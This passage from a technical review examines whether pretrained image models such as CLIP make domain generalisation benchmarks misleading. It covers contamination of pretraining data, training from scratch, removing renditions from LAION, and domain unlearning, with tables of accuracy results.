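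Yu and colleagues interpret the pattern as leakage of information about the test domain. With enough source data, fine-tuning should normally do better because it can learn from that data. If it does worse, most of the target accuracy must come from the pretrained weights. A domain generalisation method could then rank higher just by preserving those weights better, without learning anything from the source domains that helps on new ones.

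Yu and colleagues also mention another explanation. Fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features, which ERM++ tries to limit, so linear probing does better than fine-tuning when the features are good and the shift is large. This could happen even if the pretraining data contained nothing like the target. Better results from linear probing therefore show that the pretrained features suit the target, but not why.

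### Pretraining without class labels, and no pretraining

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with self-supervised weights, trained on ImageNet images without their class labels. The table gives average accuracy on OfficeHome. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and MoCo is a self-supervised method.

| Network | Pretraining | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | With class labels | 62.3 | 58.5 |
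| ResNet-50 | With class labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Without (MoCo-v2) | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | With class labels | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Without (MoCo-v3) | 61.0 | 68.0 |

The advantage of linear probing disappeared with self-supervised weights but not with a smaller or larger network. Yu and colleagues conclude that self-supervised weights leak less and recommend them for comparing methods. These weights still come from ImageNet photographs, so pretraining includes the same styles and omits only the class names. The features may also be less suited to a linear classifier, which would make fine-tuning look better whether or not anything had leaked.

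Training from scratch is a cleaner test, but only DomainNet and NICO++ are large enough for it. On NICO++ photographs, pooled training reached 71.1% from self-supervised weights and 49.1% from scratch. The next table shows the effect on each style in DomainNet.

| DomainNet target | From scratch | Self-supervised weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 42.9 | 54.8 | 11.9 |
| Paintings | 37.2 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
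| Sketches | 40.8 | 46.6 | 5.8 |
| Infographics | 12.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| Clipart | 53.6 | 57.8 | 4.2 |
| Quick drawings | 12.8 | 12.7 | −0.1 |

Pretraining on ImageNet helped most on photographs and not at all on quick drawings, which consist of a few lines. This is good evidence that the benefit of pretraining depends on how much the target domain resembles the pretraining data.

The choice of weights also changed the ranking of methods. RSC, the feature-muting method, rose from seventh of ten with supervised weights to second with self-supervised ones. Fishr, which makes gradients vary similarly across domains, fell from third to eighth with ResNet-50. On DomainNet with training from scratch, CORAL scored 2.0 points below pooled training, but SWAD, which needs no domain labels, still scored 4.2 points above it.

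The rank correlation with the results of training from scratch was 0.26 for supervised weights and about 0.6 for both kinds of self-supervised weights. With only ten methods, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so these correlations only weakly support the recommendation.

### Whether using pretrained knowledge is cheating

A developer who wants an accurate product has no reason to avoid good pretrained weights. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where a system trained on billions of people rarely has to generalise to a new face, and its users are happy if it works. Yu and colleagues agree that anyone who cares only about test accuracy should use the strongest weights available. They object only to using those weights to judge how well a method transfers knowledge from the source domains to the target.

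Both positions are reasonable because they concern different decisions. Someone choosing a finished classifier should test it with its pretraining included, provided that the test domain is as well represented in the pretraining data as the domain where the classifier will be used. PACS photographs may meet that condition for a photo-sorting app but not for a hospital that stains its tissue slides in an unusual way. Someone choosing between training methods needs to know how much of the accuracy comes from each method rather than from pretraining.

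### CLIP without drawings and paintings

The problem is harder to avoid with web data, because nobody has recorded the style of each image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of contamination. In sample contamination, the training data contain copies or near-copies of test images. In domain contamination, they contain other images from the test domain, such as sketches of different objects.

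An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data, and a CLIP model trained on the remaining images still generalised well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of those images were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clipart. The data had no domain labels, so they had to create them before they could remove all the renditions.

1. Start with LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and use a version without near-duplicates. This leaves about 200 million images.
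2. Label 19,000 of them by hand, along with 1,000 images from each of twelve test sets. An image with fine, realistic texture is natural, and one with flat or simplified texture is a rendition. Images that mix the two or consist mainly of text are ambiguous.
3. Train domain classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled web images, starting from a pretrained CLIP network. A three-way classifier was the best at finding natural images, and a two-way classifier was the best at finding renditions.
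4. Set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the images it selects from the validation data are correct, then apply it to the whole collection.

These strict thresholds produced a set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions, and left 64% of the collection ambiguous. On separate test data, about 95% of the images that the natural-image classifier selected were natural, so up to roughly three million of the 57 million may not be purely natural. Any renditions among them would make the effect of removing renditions look smaller than it is.

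Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. The table shows the models' average accuracy on natural and rendition test sets, after the same classifiers had removed images that did not belong in each set.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
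| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on random web images, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The relative drop on renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that adding more photographs would not by itself close the gap.

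Natural images still helped the network classify renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. The paper's text gives the best mixture as one rendition for every one to three natural images, but a figure caption reverses this ratio.

The classifiers' results also showed that the benchmarks' domain labels were unreliable. In DomainNet, at least 5% of the images in each of the real, clipart, painting and infographic domains were in the wrong group, such as photographs labelled as clipart. A leave-one-domain-out test that holds out the real domain therefore still trains on some photographs.

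### The effect of more varied training domains

Training only on natural images removes the target style, but also every other style that might help a model generalise to it. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained small CLIP models on captioned photographs and added other DomainNet styles, keeping the training sets at comparable sizes. The table gives accuracy on sketches of a fixed set of test classes, with each class weighted equally.

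| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5 |
| Natural images and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, with sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The same, with sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes | 36.9 |
| The same, with sketches of the test classes | 44.3 |

Adding other styles, without deliberately adding any sketches, recovered 10.6 points (43%) of the 24.8-point gap between the first and last rows. This is real generalisation to a new domain, and it supports the theory and the MMDG-Bench results in which the variety of sources mattered. Some of the styles Kempf and colleagues added helped a lot, while others slightly lowered accuracy on the target.

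Including part of the target domain in the pretraining data did not always help. Sketches of other DomainNet classes lowered accuracy by two points, possibly because the model learned to associate sketches with only those classes. Sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers raised accuracy by 6.8 points. The effect of including a domain in pretraining therefore depends on which classes appear in it.

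CLIP failed on quick drawings even with varied training data. When that data included quick drawings of some classes, CLIP recognised 50.7% of quick drawings from those classes but only 1.7% from other classes. Half of the captions named the style, which gave the model a kind of domain label. Removing the style from the captions brought the features of quick drawings closer to those of other images, but accuracy on quick drawings from the other classes was still only 0.7%. Kempf and colleagues found that the features and connections the network used for quick drawings overlapped less with those it used for other styles, which could explain why knowledge of a class did not transfer to quick drawings.

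### Images that pretraining learned badly

Even if the pretraining data contain a test domain, the network may have learned some of its images badly. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, compared two ways to predict which test images a fine-tuned CLIP model classifies correctly. The similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. The alignment score, which is the similarity before fine-tuning between the image's features and those of a text naming its correct class, predicted accuracy strongly.

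They used the score to divide the five usual image benchmarks into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images that scored above 0.4, which often contained the written class name. The table gives the average accuracy of networks that all started from the same CLIP weights.

| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
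|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Pooled training | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| In-domain reference | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood and MIRO, which both keep the network close to its pretrained state, beat pooled training by at least ten points on both groups of images. CORAL, which uses domain labels, did slightly worse than pooled training on both. Preserving pretrained knowledge therefore helped far more here than knowing the source domains.

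Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn few new general features. The fall from 84.7% to 57.1% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because poorly aligned images are also harder. Many show a small object in a large scene, and even the reference, which was trained on data from all the domains, lost 15 points on the poorly aligned images. CLIPood's gap to the reference was 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Most of both gaps came from the camera-trap images of Terra Incognita. On the other four benchmarks, the average gaps were 0.4 and 7.6 points. Teterwak and colleagues also chose the dividing score of 0.21 after seeing where accuracy began to rise, which sharpens the contrast.

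### Grading datasets by how unfamiliar they are

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* replaces the division into seen and unseen domains with a scale. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Each dataset's unfamiliarity score is the average of two measures:

- An image measure, from a network designed to be less certain about images that lie far from ImageNet.
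- A text measure. CLIP chooses among the dataset's class names and ImageNet's together, and the measure is the total probability it gives to the dataset's own names.

The gain from fine-tuning on ImageNet fell as the score rose, with a correlation of −0.76. On the most unfamiliar datasets, every method that retrained the whole network did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. Methods that changed only a few parameters, such as learned prompts, gained one or two points.

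The correlation was −0.61 for the text measure alone and −0.10 for the image measure. The scale therefore seems to reflect new classes more than new image styles, and domain generalisation usually concerns new styles. The scale also measures distance from ImageNet rather than from CLIP's web data, so images like those in a high-scoring dataset could still be common on the web.

### Making a model forget a domain

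Retraining a model like CLIP without a given domain is too expensive for most researchers, so *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* tries to make CLIP forget the domain instead. The method trains CLIP on two tasks at once. Ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images preserves general knowledge. In the other task, a small added network learns to distinguish the features of DomainNet images from those of random noise, while CLIP learns to make them indistinguishable. The table compares CLIP before this training, after the ordinary training alone, and after both tasks together.

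| Test images | Original CLIP | Ordinary training only | With forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet clipart | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet real photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 12.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| Average of 33 other datasets | 51.1 | 49.7 | 45.5 |

The last three columns show that the model forgot DomainNet rather than the styles in it. Accuracy fell by 12.4 points on DomainNet's sketches but by only 1.6 on ImageNet-Sketch. Forgetting can also go too far. Accuracy on quick drawings was 0.3%, the same as guessing among 345 classes, while the network that Yu and colleagues trained from scratch on other styles got 12.8% without seeing any quick drawings.

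The researchers then fine-tuned the altered model on ImageNet with their own method, CLIP-DCA, which adds an output that learns to recognise image style from the 512 generated styles and trains the class output to be uncorrelated with the style output. CLIP-DCA averaged 52.1% on the 33 datasets, against 43.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, CLIP-DCA also trained on the 595,000 captioned images, and ordinary fine-tuning with the same images reached 49.0%, so the method itself contributed about three points.

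Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025) give further reasons for caution about forgetting in *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They distinguish exact unlearning, which produces the model that training without the data would have produced, from approximations that take less computation. They tried to make CLIP stop recognising images in some styles so that, for example, a self-driving car would not mistake a car drawn on an advertisement for a real one. CLIP's features for different styles overlap so much that suppressing one style affects the others. With a standard method for forgetting one OfficeHome style, CLIP still recognised about 60% of that style's images. With their own method, which first separates the styles, it still recognised about 36%. Their method also needs a domain label for every training image.

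*Open Vocabulary Domain Unlearning* (2026) argues that tests of this kind leak information because they use the same classes for forgetting and testing, and proposes testing on classes not used for forgetting. Ahmed et al. (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, write that earlier work had not examined whether forgetting a class in one style also affects that class in other styles.

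A model that no longer gives the right answers may still keep most of what it learned. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that when models were made to forget whole classes, accuracy on those classes fell to nearly zero early in the process, but a new final layer trained on the frozen features recovered most of it. This matters for domain generalisation because the model is trained further after the forgetting, which could bring the hidden knowledge back. However, a new final layer also reached substantial accuracy on a model retrained without the forgotten classes, because features learned from other classes were useful for them too. Good results from a new final layer therefore don't prove that the model once saw the data.

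On this evidence, forgetting is a useful stress test because it shows which methods depend on the suppressed knowledge. But it is a poor substitute for a model that never saw the domain. Forgetting can remove too little or too much, and checking for either requires retraining a model without the domain, which the procedure was meant to avoid.

### What "unseen" can mean for a web-trained model

For a model pretrained on web data, "unseen" usually means only that the target domain was absent from the labelled source data. To show that it was also absent from the pretraining data, someone must define the domain and build a classifier to detect it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed thousands of hand labels to separate two broad groups, and they could not confidently assign most images to either. A narrower domain, such as slides stained at one hospital, would need its own labels, and the training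 data for many pretrained models are not public.

It is more certain that test samples were absent from the pretraining data if they were private, or did not yet exist, when the web collection was made. Slides from a new scanner cannot have been in an older collection, but similar slides may have been, so the domain may still have been represented in pretraining.

A developer can also measure how well the pretrained model already performs on a target domain by testing it before any training on the source domains and comparing its score with an in-domain reference. This requires class labels for some target images but no domain labels for the web data. In the experiments of Teterwak and colleagues, CLIP without fine-tuning scored 97.0% on PACS, where the in-domain reference scored 97.2%, so a domain generalisation method could add almost nothing. On Terra Incognita, CLIP scored 33.2% and the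 reference 92.4%. Part of that gap may come from class names that CLIP represents poorly, but it leaves far more room to test what a method learns from the source domains.
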